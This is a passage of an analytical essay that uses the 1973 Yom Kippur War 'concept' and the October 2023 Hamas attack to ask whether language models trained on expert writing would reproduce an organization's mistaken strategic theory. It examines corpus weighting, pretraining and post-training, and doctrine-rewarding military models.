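# Would a language model trained on expert consensus repeat an organization's strategic misconception?

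## The Israeli concept of 1973 and the argument that a language model would repeat it

The Yom Kippur War began at about two in the afternoon of 6 October 1973, when Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian forces attacked the Golan Heights. Israel had taken both territories in the Six-Day War of 1967 and held them with a small standing army. Four-fifths of Israel's soldiers were reservists, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, an account of the intelligence failure, and its generals counted on at least two days' warning to mobilise them. The generals got less than ten hours. Israel recovered and won on the battlefield, but suffered 2,656 dead and 7,250 wounded.

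The warning was missing because Israeli Military Intelligence trusted a theory about the conditions under which Egypt would fight. It judged that Egypt had not met those conditions and took the massing of troops along the canal for an exercise. Israelis later called this theory "the concept" (*konzeptziya* in Hebrew), and it became a standard case in the study of strategic surprise.

The Israeli case also raises a question about large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on an enormous body of writing, much of which reports what experts think. If the experts share a mistaken theory about an adversary, would a model trained on their writing repeat it, and keep repeating it as evidence against it accumulated?

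### The concept and its Egyptian source

The official wording comes from a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice of Israel's Supreme Court. In its interim report the Agranat Commission (1974) gave the concept two parts:

- Egypt would not launch a war against Israel until it had enough air power to strike deep inside the country, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
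- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Together, these assumptions give an analyst a simple rule: as long as Egypt lacks the aircraft, it will not attack, and so neither will Syria.

The emphasis on airfields came from the 1967 war. Doran recounts in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that on the morning of 5 June, Israeli jets destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in successive waves, ending any Arab hope of winning. An Egyptian planner who remembered that morning had good reason to want a way to counter Israeli air power before going to war again.

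Israel knew this reasoning from a spy, Ashraf Marwan, who was the son-in-law of President Gamal Abdel Nasser and later a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London in 1969. According to Brookings, he handed over the complete Egyptian order of battle, the plans for the canal crossing, and minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin. He reported that Sadat would not attack unless he had other Arab partners and a way to reduce Israel's air superiority. To counter Israel's air force, Sadat wanted long-range fighter-bombers and Scuds, surface-to-surface missiles that could reach Tel Aviv. Only the Soviet Union could supply these weapons.

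*Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* likewise treats Marwan's documents as the foundation of the concept, but adds that he later became a double agent and misled the Mossad about the hour of the attack. Brookings agrees with most experts and repeated Mossad reviews that he was a genuine source. On either view, the core of the concept began as Egyptian material that Israeli analysts had good reason to trust when they received it.

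The accounts differ on what the weapon Egypt lacked was for. In the commission's wording, Egypt needed to knock out the Israeli air force at its bases. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, describes a counter-deterrent, a weapon that could hit Israeli cities and so persuade Israel to spare Egyptian ones while the two armies fought in Sinai. A few dozen Scuds might be enough to threaten cities, but they would hardly paralyse an air force. Whether Egypt had met the condition by October 1973 therefore depends partly on which version is used.

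The concept also had a record of success. In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would come in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, told the cabinet on 24 April that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May. May passed quietly, which understandably raised everybody's confidence in him. But the quiet May was weak evidence for the concept, because it was equally compatible with Egypt planning to attack in the autumn.

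By then the Israeli theory was broader than the Egyptian one it came from, which rested on a shortage that Soviet deliveries could end. As Brookings describes it, the Israeli version held that Israel's superiority was so great that any Arab offensive must fail, and that Arab leaders knew this and would not go to war for years. Zaki Shalom, working from documents of 1973 in INSS's *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, finds an even wider set of beliefs. His main evidence is a speech that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan gave to senior security officials on 17 July 1973. Dayan said little about aircraft. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted calm, that the Arab states were divided, that Sadat was a weak leader and that the Egyptian public was tired and apathetic. He accepted that some Egyptian units might open fire along the canal, but said that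 planned, total war was "not on the horizon in the near future".

An analyst can check the version about fighter-bombers against shipping records, but no delivery would refute the version based on a belief in Arab apathy.

### How the concept outlived its grounds

During 1972 Sadat settled on a smaller war. Egypt would cross the canal, take and hold a strip of Sinai, and rely on the resulting crisis to start negotiations that would return the rest. The army would have to keep Israeli aircraft away from its bridges for some days, which Soviet surface-to-air missiles on the Egyptian bank could do without any need to bomb airfields in Israel. According to Brookings, Marwan reported this change too, telling the Mossad after April 1973 that Sadat now thought the missiles were enough for a crossing and an advance of about five miles.

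The concept was that there would be no war unless Egypt got the weapon. This stopped being true when the Egyptian president's reasoning changed, which an inventory of his arsenal could not show. An analyst who watched for the weapon, and correctly reported that it had not come, would still have felt reassured every month.

In Oren's slightly different account, a limited campaign in Sinai had been part of Sadat's thinking all along, and the Israelis knew it, but they did not fully allow for the possibility that Sadat, if desperate enough, might fight before his arsenal was ready. In both accounts, Egypt went to war without the long-range aircraft.

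Oren puts the Scuds in Egypt from early summer 1973, but Brookings puts them there from August. Israeli analysts argued over whether the missiles had arrived and whether Soviet instructors controlled them, and concluded that the Egyptian army probably could not use them yet. On the eve of the war, a report from an Israeli source, held in the Israel State Archives, still described Egypt's new medium-range missiles as not operational. On the reading of the concept that required only a threat to cities, the Scuds may have come close to fulfilling its condition.

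### The commission's finding and Oren's objection

The Agranat Commission concluded that the concept had "in practice become obsolete" before the war, and listed "obdurate adherence" to it first among three reasons for the failure. Another reason was that Zeira had assured the army he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The commission found no grounds for this assurance, but the army had built its defence plans on it. The remaining reason was that the research department explained the reports that arrived in the last days before the war in terms of the concept.

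The commission found that Zeira, who had held his post for only a year, adopted "patterns of thought" that the research department had settled before he came, and made them more rigid. Aryeh Shalev, who had run research since 1967, testified that he had treated the concept flexibly and had been ready to reassess it from time to time. The commission compared his testimony with his department's papers and found that his evaluations had never left the concept's framework. No other body offered a rival assessment, because only Military Intelligence evaluated intelligence for the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister. The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It found no fault with the precautions Dayan had taken, because he had followed his military advisers, and it praised Prime Minister Golda Meir for deciding on the morning of the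 war to mobilise.

Many Israelis thought this was lopsided. The Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* records that the cabinet itself discussed the limits on the commission's authority and its failure to address ministerial responsibility. According to JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment*, people were still asking when the final report appeared whether Meir and Dayan had held a mistaken conception of their own.

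Oren, a columnist who has covered Israeli security for decades, develops that suspicion into a full objection. He argues that governments need working assumptions to plan, and that having them is neither dogma nor groupthink. In his account, the assumption about Egypt was sound intelligence taken from Egyptian discussions and documents, and the analysts debated it, as the dispute over the Scuds shows. Their mistake about the Scuds was an error of fact. Some thirty-six hours before the attack, Dayan, Elazar and later Meir stopped relying on the estimate of "low probability" and took the possibility of war as their working assumption. They still left the reserves at home, because they believed that the regular army could stop an attack by itself. Oren considers this belief about the outcome of a war, expressed in the motto "The regulars will block", to be the real *konzepzia*, rather than the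 commission's concept, which concerned the likelihood of war. He ties it to Meir's refusal to offer more in negotiation, since a government that feels safe behind its lines has little reason to trade them.

Other writers support parts of this. Israel Hayom's *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020) points out that the General Staff wanted to open any war with a preemptive strike, although diplomacy had made permission very unlikely, and that its plans for a defensive war suffered as a result. Historians remain split on whether diplomacy could have averted the war. Gelber lists Uri Bar-Joseph, Yigal Kipnis, and Boaz Vanetik with Zaki Shalom among those who say it could have, and Hagai Tsoref and Meir Boimfeld among those who reject the claim.

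The documents do not support Oren's stronger statement that the records of the period show the commission's diagnosis to be false. On 3 October, three days before the war, Shalev briefed Meir and her advisers. *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), a translation of the commission's report, records that an Egyptian-Syrian war did not seem likely to him because there had been "no change in their assessment of the state of forces". Shalev was using the concept as a premise, and nobody present disagreed. Elazar used the part about Syria as well. He told the commission, in testimony that Ynetnews reported, that he had repeated "over and over" that Syria would not attack alone, and that he had relied on Military Intelligence's certainty about the Egyptian drill.

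Oren is more convincing when he says that the forecast does not explain everything, and the Agranat Commission partly agrees with him. It faulted the army for having no detailed plan to hold both fronts with regular troops alone, and it held that Elazar should have recommended an extensive call-up on the morning of 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* also criticizes the commission's method, arguing that because the commission knew how things ended, it separated signals from noise more sharply than anybody could have done at the time. Israel probably held two linked beliefs, that Egypt would not attack yet and that an attack would fail quickly. The commission emphasized the belief about Egypt's intentions and Oren emphasizes the one about Israel's strength, but both helped keep the reserves at home.

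### What makes a belief a strategic conception

A *strategic conception*, in the sense the 1973 case suggests, is an organization's shared theory of what an adversary will do and under what conditions. Most importantly, the organization interprets new evidence through this theory.

Having such a theory is not a fault in itself. In INSS's *The War of Attrition*, Dov Tamari complains that the Agranat Commission turned "conception" into a dirty word, although no person or organization can make sense of its surroundings without one. In his view, the conception has to keep fitting those surroundings, and its holders have to be able to tell when it no longer does. Yaalon (2018), in *The Six Day War*, similarly argues that the roughly ten levels of a wartime hierarchy, from the cabinet to the individual soldier, cannot coordinate without a shared conceptual language, but that they have to be aware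 they are using one.

A conception is easy to confuse with a *consensus*, which is agreement on some statement. Experts may agree that Egypt is weaker than Israel without using that belief to interpret anything, and an agency may privately hold a conception that outside experts have never heard of.

A *prior* is the probability that somebody gives to a hypothesis before considering the new evidence. Evidence then changes it by a fixed rule:

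odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives war a probability of 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. Five reports arrive, each three times as probable if war is coming as if it is not. The odds grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and war becomes about 93 percent probable. A colleague starts from the same 5 percent but holds a theory on which an exercise would produce nearly all of these reports anyway, so that each is only 1.1 times as probable under war. Her odds grow by a factor of about 1.6, and she ends near 8 percent. The two analysts had identical priors. They differed in the likelihood ratios, and that is where a conception does its damage. (The multiplication assumes that the reports are independent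 of one another under each hypothesis. Real reports seldom are, since one large exercise would generate many of them at once, and this is part of what made the exercise such an attractive explanation.)

A *mere error* is a wrong belief that one good fact can correct. The misjudged state of the Scuds was one. In Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force officer and intelligence analyst, uses Rob Johnston's definitions to distinguish errors from failures. An intelligence error is a factual inaccuracy that comes from poor or incomplete data, while an intelligence failure occurs when wrong or missing assumptions leave a whole organization surprised. Nizamis compares a conception to a scientific paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's sense, a framework so basic to a field's work that its members find it very hard to discard. Careers, plans and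 public statements come to depend on it.

*Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) takes up a similar distinction that Zvi Lanir drew from the victim's side. A situational surprise is an unexpected enemy action that still fits the victim's picture of the world, while a fundamental surprise shows that the picture itself is wrong. Lanir counted 1973 as fundamental because Israelis discovered that they had misjudged their own military and social strength, which is rather close to Oren's complaint.

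### The argument about language models

A language model gets its dispositions in two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, developers gather a very large corpus of text and divide it into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining thus lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which measures how well the model predicts what people wrote but has no term for whether what they wrote was true. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, or on rewards for replies that meet some standard.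 A user of the finished model asks a question in a prompt, which may include documents. Those documents affect the answer but ordinarily don't change the model's internal numbers.

The argument that a model would have repeated the Israeli concept applies either to a model whose training text stops before October 1973, or to a present-day model and a present-day concept whose failure nobody has yet written about. It does not apply to a present-day model answering questions about 1973, because that model's training text includes accounts of how the war began.

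1. The text on which the model trains favours the prevailing expert view. Writing that states this view is more frequent, or carries more authority, than writing that states its rivals.
2. Training reproduces that weighting in the model, or strengthens it.
3. Evidence against the prevailing view, when a user puts it before the model, does not overcome the weighting.
4. Therefore the model, asked what the adversary will do, states the concept.

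Premise 1, a claim about archives, is less obvious than it looks. The Egyptian core of the concept reached Israel as secret documents, which no public corpus of 1973 would have contained. The premise therefore holds only if the same theory, or something near it, also circulated in newspapers, journals and speeches, and outweighed the alternatives there.

Premise 2 combines the claim that a model reproduces the weighting of opinion in its training texts with the stronger claim that it amplifies that weighting. Suppose that nine in ten relevant texts say that Egypt will not attack. A model that reproduced this weighting would give the opposite answer about one time in ten, so a user who asked repeatedly would see it, whereas a model that amplified the weighting might never give that answer. Pretraining and post-training could also affect the weighting differently, so the premise has to be checked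 for each stage.

If only premises 1 and 2 hold, the model starts from a prior that matches the consensus of its sources, as a well-read newcomer to an intelligence department might, and good evidence could still change its assessment. It has something like a strategic conception, in the sense defined above, only if it also discounts that evidence, as premise 3 claims. The comparison with the research department of 1973 therefore depends mainly on premise 3.

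The argument concludes that a model would repeat the concept, which doesn't directly show that the model's answer would be wrong. A model that had stated the concept in late April 1973, when the question was whether Egypt would attack in May, would have been right. The belief that misled Israel may have been that Egypt would not attack, or that the regular army could hold if it did. A model could be asked about either, and it might repeat the prevailing answer to one question and not the other. Even if one of the argument's premises is false, a model could still state the concept for another reason, such as a user's question that takes it for granted.

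Even if the argument is correct, two questions remain. The first is whether a user can get the model to give alternatives when its unprompted answer is the concept. It might give a *base rate*, meaning how often comparable states in comparable positions have attacked, or a *minority hypothesis*, an explanation that few experts hold but that the evidence does not exclude, such as a limited war under a missile screen in 1973. The second is whether anyone would believe the model's answer. In the autumn of 1973, some of Israel's officers and agents warned that war was coming, but the estimate remained "low probability" until the morning the war began.

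## Whether the prevailing view and its rivals were in the text

According to premise 1, a model's training text favours the prevailing expert view. Whether it does depends on where the text comes from. A developer building a model to advise a government could train it on three bodies of text:

- *published opinion*, which includes newspapers, scholarship and the public speeches of leaders on both sides
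- *the organization's own assessments*, the estimates and memoranda that its analysts write for their superiors, mostly in secret
- *raw material from the adversary*, such as intercepted calls, stolen documents and agents' reports that no analyst has yet interpreted

In 1973 the official assessments leaned heavily toward the view that war was unlikely. Published opinion probably did too, although its reasons had little to do with the secret documents behind the Israeli concept. The raw material contained much more talk of war, but much of that talk gave the wrong date.

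### Published opinion before the war

The best test of published opinion would be to count the articles from 1972 and 1973 that did and did not expect an Egyptian attack, weighted by readership. Without such a count, the evidence comes from people who reported the common view at the time or described it later. In *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the CIA historian Matthew Penney (2012) describes two pieces of conventional wisdom that hardly anyone disputed. One was that the Six-Day War had proved Israel so superior that the Arab states would avoid another war at all costs. The other was that Arabs were unsuited to modern warfare and could not fool analysts well enough to achieve surprise. People could hold both beliefs without access to secrets, because they came from a famous victory and a stereotype.

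Israelis had similar grounds for confidence. In his Small Wars Journal article, Nizamis quotes Shlomo Ben-Ami on the "national mood of complacency" that politicians helped create. According to *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Israelis also assumed that the borders won in 1967 were so secure that any attack would fail, and that this would deter the Arabs from attacking.

A model trained on open text could therefore have produced the Israeli forecast without access to Marwan's reports. Its forecast would have been the broader version, which no delivery of weapons could have disproved.

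The rival view was also public, and it came from Sadat himself, who was best placed to know. He called 1971 the "year of decision", and Penney writes that he threatened war at many points in the two years before October 1973. Some officials took such language seriously. In April 1973 Yuri Andropov (1973), chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service, pointed to growing anti-Israeli propaganda in Egypt and Syria and to the readiness of their armies. He thought that Arab states might resume fighting before or during the coming summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. The summit took place in June, and no war broke out before or during it.

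Publicly available text included explicit threats of war, each followed by months of quiet and presumably by commentary that treated it as a bluff. A model trained to predict such text would probably have predicted the same after the next threat.

### The American assessments of 1973

The American record is especially useful for studying an organization's own assessments because the CIA has released much of it and it contains a clear dissent.

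On 20 April 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger (1973), passed on reports in *Egyptian Military Intentions* that Sadat was talking more often and more seriously about breaking the ceasefire. In a memorandum of 5 May, *Middle East Military Situation* (1973), CIA analysts interpreted the Arab moves as psychological pressure on the United States and Israel, and doubted that Sadat would try a major operation within six weeks. Ten days later, in *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions*, Harold Saunders (1973) told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Egypt was holding mock air raids, civil defence exercises and "war" meetings, but that the agencies did not regard these as practical steps towards war.

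The fullest statement came on 17 May in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. In the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), the estimators judged substantial fighting unlikely "in the next few weeks". They noted that Sadat's threats and troop movements were consistent with both preparing for war and trying to stimulate diplomacy, so they gave this evidence a likelihood ratio not far from 1. They also expected any fighting in 1973 to be limited on the ground. They thought Egypt might send brief commando raids into Sinai or fire artillery across the canal, but could not seize and hold any part of the peninsula against Israeli opposition, and that Syria's participation "would matter little in military terms".

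Yet the estimators also set out most of the case for expecting war. They wrote that if diplomacy disappointed Sadat again, he might be unable to resist using force to make Washington act. He could also become so trapped by his own threats that doing nothing seemed more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking. If Egypt did fight, it would do so despite the military consequences. They expected the danger to rise if the UN debates and the June summit gave Sadat nothing useful.

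Two weeks later, Roger Merrick of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) used similar reasoning to make a forecast. In a memorandum dated 31 May, he wrote that the chance of war between Egypt and Israel "by autumn" was "better than even". He argued that Sadat would fight to draw the great powers into negotiations over Sinai, rather than for specific military objectives, and he expected prolonged oil embargoes if war came. The National Security Archive (2013), a group that publishes declassified documents, released the memorandum.

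The majority's estimate and the State Department memorandum are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both give Sadat much the same motive, and a war can be unlikely in the next few weeks but likely by autumn. Training a model on both would have exposed it to the minority hypothesis twice, as the memorandum's main point and as a series of reservations in the estimate.

Official judgements became firmer over the summer. Richard Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, recalls a joint study from July 1973 in which the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency stated flatly that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. Penney quotes the agencies' view of 4 October that major hostilities remained unlikely "for the immediate future". On the day the war began, the Central Intelligence Bulletin carried the judgement that a military adventure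 would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

Accounts of what happened to the State Department's dissent differ. Merrick recalled that INR and the department's Near East office argued about it until the war broke out. Shryock writes that the analysts forgot it, and considers this the biggest mystery of the affair. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence* partly supports him, since it treats the May memorandum as more alarmist than INR's assessments on the eve of the war. It also records INR head Ray Cline's claim that he prepared a private warning on 5 October but could not get it to Kissinger in time.

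### What the post-mortem found

In December 1973 a staff serving all the US agencies completed a post-mortem on the failure. Shryock, who bore much of the responsibility for the post-mortem programme, described it four years later from memory and press reports. The staff had read all the relevant intelligence published since May, reviewed thousands of raw reports and interviewed scores of officials. They concluded that analysts had received plenty of evidence of a coming attack and had rejected it because of a "faulty syllogism":

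1. An Arab attack could only end in a disastrous Arab defeat.
2. Any rational leader could foresee this.
3. Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, were rational.
4. Therefore they would not attack.

This argument reaches the same conclusion as the Israeli concept by different reasoning. It does not involve fighter-bombers or Scuds, and anyone who had read about 1967 could have made it. Its weakness is the inference that a leader who expects to lose on the battlefield would be irrational to attack. Penney points out that such a leader may still have good reason to attack if fighting restores his country's prestige or forces others to press for a better settlement.

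But the American analysts were not fully independent of the Israelis. Penney lists over-reliance on Israel's judgement of its own security among the common explanations for the failure. According to the CIA's history, some senior estimators at the Defense Intelligence Agency tended to accept Israeli evaluations uncritically and to override more cautious junior analysts. Several American documents could therefore repeat one Israeli judgement. Developers usually remove duplicate passages from training text, but this would not remove a judgement that another agency had restated in different words.

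Premise 1 mostly holds for the official assessments, in both frequency and authority. The post-mortem staff found no official statement resembling a warning from any office responsible for finished analysis, although this does not fit well with their calling the INR memorandum "a case of wisdom lost". Penney points out that analysts debated the possibility of war and wrote about it, contrary to the common belief that they ignored it. The rival view was therefore in the text, but with less weight.

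Some doubts never reached the files. According to Shryock, an analyst told a handful of officials a few days before the attack that war might be imminent, but nobody put the warning in writing. When Brezhnev warned Kissinger in June that war was coming, Kissinger told nobody at the State Department. The INR memorandum went missing. William Burr of the National Security Archive looked for it on and off for fifteen years, government historians with security clearances could not find a copy, and in 2011 the CIA reported that it could not either. CIA staff found it while preparing documents for a conference in January 2013.

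A model trained on the State Department's files could easily have missed this memorandum. Today's internet overrepresents lost forecasts that came true, because people write articles about them but not about most of the lost forecasts that were wrong.

### Raw reports from Egypt and Syria

Material from the Arab side gave war much more weight. The CIA's *Intelligence Information Cable* (1973) of 14 May reported that knowledgeable Egyptian observers had departed from a view they had expressed for some time. According to Penney, who quotes the cable, they now considered it "unrealistic and naive" to think that Sadat was bluffing. The CIA marked the cable as information it had not finally evaluated.

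In *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo*, the American diplomat Greene reported that Sadat had apparently told high-level visitors he would attack in June or July. But Greene thought Sadat mainly wanted to influence Washington. He added that Sadat seemed to have "no clear idea of what he is going to do" and perhaps believed his own threats while he was making them. Sadat did not attack in either month.

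The September reports were better. Penney describes a mid-September report that Syria was preparing for war under the guise of training and had planned a joint operation with Egypt. By 29 September the CIA had obtained a plan for an assault by at least four Syrian divisions along an 80-kilometre front, which showed the deployment of some units down to brigade level. But it also had a report dated 3 October in which a Syrian officer described the build-up as defensive.

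A model trained on this material would probably have taken war more seriously than the official estimators did, but it would also have been more likely to predict an attack in June. Raw material lacks the analysts' conception but contains the adversary's bluffs, changes of mind and deceptions, so removing the analysts' writing from the corpus does not by itself produce better forecasts.

The cutoff date also matters. A model trained on Marwan's reports up to early 1972 would have learned the concept from the Egyptians themselves. Including his reports from after April 1973 would have added the information that Sadat had changed his mind.

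### The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting more than 250. In *Strategic Surprise*, Avner Barnea (2025) writes that Israeli officers gave a low probability to an attack that morning because of the belief that "Hamas was deterred". He adds that they did not weigh this probability against the damage a surprise attack would do.

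A retired lieutenant colonel who headed the Israeli Military Intelligence branch responsible for strategic analysis of Hezbollah and Lebanon gives a fuller description in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*. He writes that the intelligence community thought Hamas cared above all about preserving its rule over Gaza. Analysts therefore assumed that permits for Gazans to work in Israel would restrain it. When Hamas stayed out of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, they took this as evidence that it was deterred. These judgments rested on a broader assumption that Israel's enemies understood its strength and would not start a war deliberately, although a miscalculation or an escalating clash might lead to one. Officials who worried about war expected it from Hezbollah or Iran.

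This was a conception in the full sense because people used it to interpret new evidence. Hamas would have stayed out of the smaller clashes whether it had accepted Israel's terms or was saving its strength for a surprise attack. The colonel writes with hindsight and worked on a different front, but he personally heard colleagues dismiss Hamas.

The three bodies of text would have differed in their support for this belief, and an internal corpus would have favoured it strongly. By the colonel's account, the intelligence community dismissed dissenters as unprofessional or inexperienced, and openly discounted the views of ministers, academics and foreign services. This implies that at least some rival views existed outside that community, and a model trained on published opinion might have been exposed to them. His account does not establish how common they were.

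Published text also contained a great deal about conceptions in general. Shmuel Bar (2024), in *7 October*, notes that in the weeks before the attack, the fiftieth anniversary of the Yom Kippur War filled Israeli media with discussion of the 1973 "conception" and whether such a failure could happen again. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned his unit in a letter that it could. A model trained on all this could have explained the failure of 1973 at length. That would not have been enough to identify the mistaken theory of 2023, because knowing that organizations hold mistaken theories does not show which of their current beliefs is mistaken.

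The raw material included Hamas's plan to seize the communities around Gaza, which Israeli officers dismissed as fantasy, and behaviour that Hamas may have meant Israel to see. The colonel believes that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, recognized Israeli contempt for his movement and worked to reinforce it. He adds that the quantity of information made matters worse, because anyone who already held a false theory could easily find reports to confirm it. An attack plan would have been a tiny fraction of the text in a corpus of that size, however important it was.

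### Unit 8200's model of intercepted speech

Unit 8200 has since trained a language model on raw material. Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, which carries an investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports that the unit used large volumes of Palestinians' phone calls and text messages to train the model to understand spoken Arabic. The unit obtained them through its surveillance of the occupied territories. A former military intelligence technologist, who said he had overseen the project, revealed part of it in a public talk. The model is meant to analyse intercepted communications. Experts told the reporters that such systems can exacerbate biases and are prone to mistakes.

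This is some distance from a system that forecasts wars, but it allows a thought experiment about a model trained only on an adversary's words. Such a model would not inherit the Israeli judgement that Hamas was deterred, because its training text would be Palestinian phone calls, not Israeli intelligence estimates. It would reflect the dialect, slang, family news, rumours, anger and fear in those calls.

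A model trained on intercepted calls would probably not learn the plans of the few people who decide on war, who have good reason not to discuss those plans by telephone. Syria's preparations in 1973 show how few people may know of an attack in advance. According to the report of 29 September, brigade commanders had received the operations order and were secretly briefing battalion commanders at their headquarters. Even a complete record of ordinary Syrian soldiers' calls might have contained nothing about the attack. Likewise, a model trained on intercepted Palestinian speech mostly reflects the population under surveillance, whose views are poor evidence of what Hamas's military leaders intend.

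The organization's conception could also return through people's decisions about whom to intercept, which calls to keep, and, later, which of the model's answers count as good. The colonel reports that Israel devoted fewer resources to Gaza before 2023 because of its low opinion of Hamas, leaving the work to a small group. An agency that regards an adversary as harmless will collect less of the text that might prove otherwise.

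### A model that rewards agreement with doctrine

In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, published in January 2026, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali take the opposite approach. They propose two models for military planning, a larger one for grand strategy and a smaller one for wargames. They report that the larger model's training text is 46 percent strategic studies and think-tank analysis, 33 percent military doctrine and declassified assessments, and 21 percent campaign histories. They list no separate collection of adversary communications.

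The unusual part is what they add to the prediction loss, the measure of error that ordinary pretraining lowers:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.15 × doctrine loss + 0.08 × temporal loss

The doctrine loss penalizes the model's output more the further it is from key doctrinal principles. This distance is measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the evidence justifies a departure, so an answer that departs from doctrine for an excellent reason is penalized as much as one that departs equally far by mistake.

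Post-training also rewards conformity. Experts chose the better plan in each of 12,340 pairs of strategic plans, judging quality and adherence to doctrine, and Imanov and colleagues trained the model further on these choices. They report that doctrinal consistency rose from 84 to 91 percent. They also list 86 percent agreement with expert consensus as one of the system's capabilities. Repeating the Israeli concept in September 1973 would have improved a model's score on that measure.

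Doctrine differs somewhat from a strategic conception because it mainly concerns how one's own forces should fight. Imanov and colleagues give unity of effort and the laws of armed conflict as examples. A planner has good reason to want a model that respects the laws of war, but the assumptions that doctrine carries along with such principles are dangerous. Israel's confidence in its regular army, which Oren considers the real *konzepzia*, was the kind of belief that gets written into plans. Training a model in this way on those plans would have encouraged it to preserve that belief.

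The penalty's effect is uncertain because embeddings often place a sentence close to its own negation. The two share a subject and most of their words. The penalty might therefore keep the model's vocabulary doctrinal without determining its conclusions, while the experts' ratings would affect the conclusions more directly. The reported results also need caution because they come from the system's own designers, who describe a corpus of 2 billion tokens but a pretraining run of 2.048 trillion, which would mean about a thousand passes over the same text. The designers say they used adversarial training to reduce bias, but a model can be free of many biases and still reproduce its manuals' views too readily.

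### When the necessary text is missing

Joel Brenner argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2026) that the data needed to avoid a surprise are often unavailable. This is a more basic problem than how a corpus weighs one view against another. Collection is hard, data get corrupted, laws restrict what agencies may use, classification keeps information separated, and an adversary's AI systems may plant false signals. Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but not to eliminate strategic surprise.

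Brenner also holds that AI will not remove the danger of misapprehending information, so his view allows for cases like the war of 1973, which at first looks like a counterexample. The American post-mortem staff called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Barnea writes that early researchers of surprise attacks blamed a shortage of information, but later work on cases such as the German invasion of the Soviet Union found reliable warnings that analysts had misread.

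His point about missing data applies better to a language model than to the analysts of 1973, who could read the September reports on Syria's divisions. A model trained on open text would not have seen those reports because they were classified. Even a model built inside the CIA would have lacked them if its training had ended in August, unless someone had put them in the prompt.

Some of the missing information may not have existed yet. If Greene was right that Sadat had not made up his mind in the spring, more collection could not have produced a record of his decision. Merrick's forecast did not depend on such a record. He concluded that war had become more likely than not because Sadat's diplomatic options were exhausted and his army was already in place.

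## How training weighs majority and minority opinion

Premise 2 is that training reproduces the weighting of opinion in the text or strengthens it. Pretraining mostly reproduces the weighting, and post-training usually strengthens it by an amount that depends heavily on the developer's data. Most of the measurements come from metaphors, stories and mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of war.

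### What a base model learns from divided opinion

A *base model* has gone through pretraining and nothing else. Its loss at each token is −log of the probability it gave that token. Suppose that a corpus contains many passages asking whether Egypt will attack this year, and that "no" follows in 90 percent of them and "yes" in 10 percent. If the model gives "no" a probability of q, its average loss on these passages is

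loss = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9, and the loss there is about 0.33 in natural logarithms. A model that assigned "no" a probability of 99 percent would have a higher loss, about 0.47, because each "yes" would add so much to it. A model that assigned "no" 100 percent would have an infinite loss at the first "yes". The objective therefore penalizes a model for overstating a consensus, and with enough text a good model ends up close to the actual split.

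The same result holds for many authors and many possible answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model can outperform the experts whose work it imitates. They began with an ideal case in which k experts contribute equally to the data and the model has unlimited examples. The model with the lowest loss is then

f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

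where f₁(y | x) is the probability that the first expert gives answer y to question x. This model holds no opinion of its own. It is an average of everybody's. In a real corpus the average runs over texts and not over people, so a prolific columnist counts for more than a quiet specialist, and a judgement that five agencies restate counts five times.

The x in the formula includes everything in the prompt. After an opening in the style of one of Sadat's speeches, a base model would make a threat of war likely, and after the heading of an intelligence bulletin it would make reassurance likely. Smaller cues work too. Suppose that the remark "Sadat has run out of diplomatic options" appears in 60 percent of the texts that expect war and 10 percent of those that do not. After that remark, the share of "yes" rises from 10 percent to

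(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 percent

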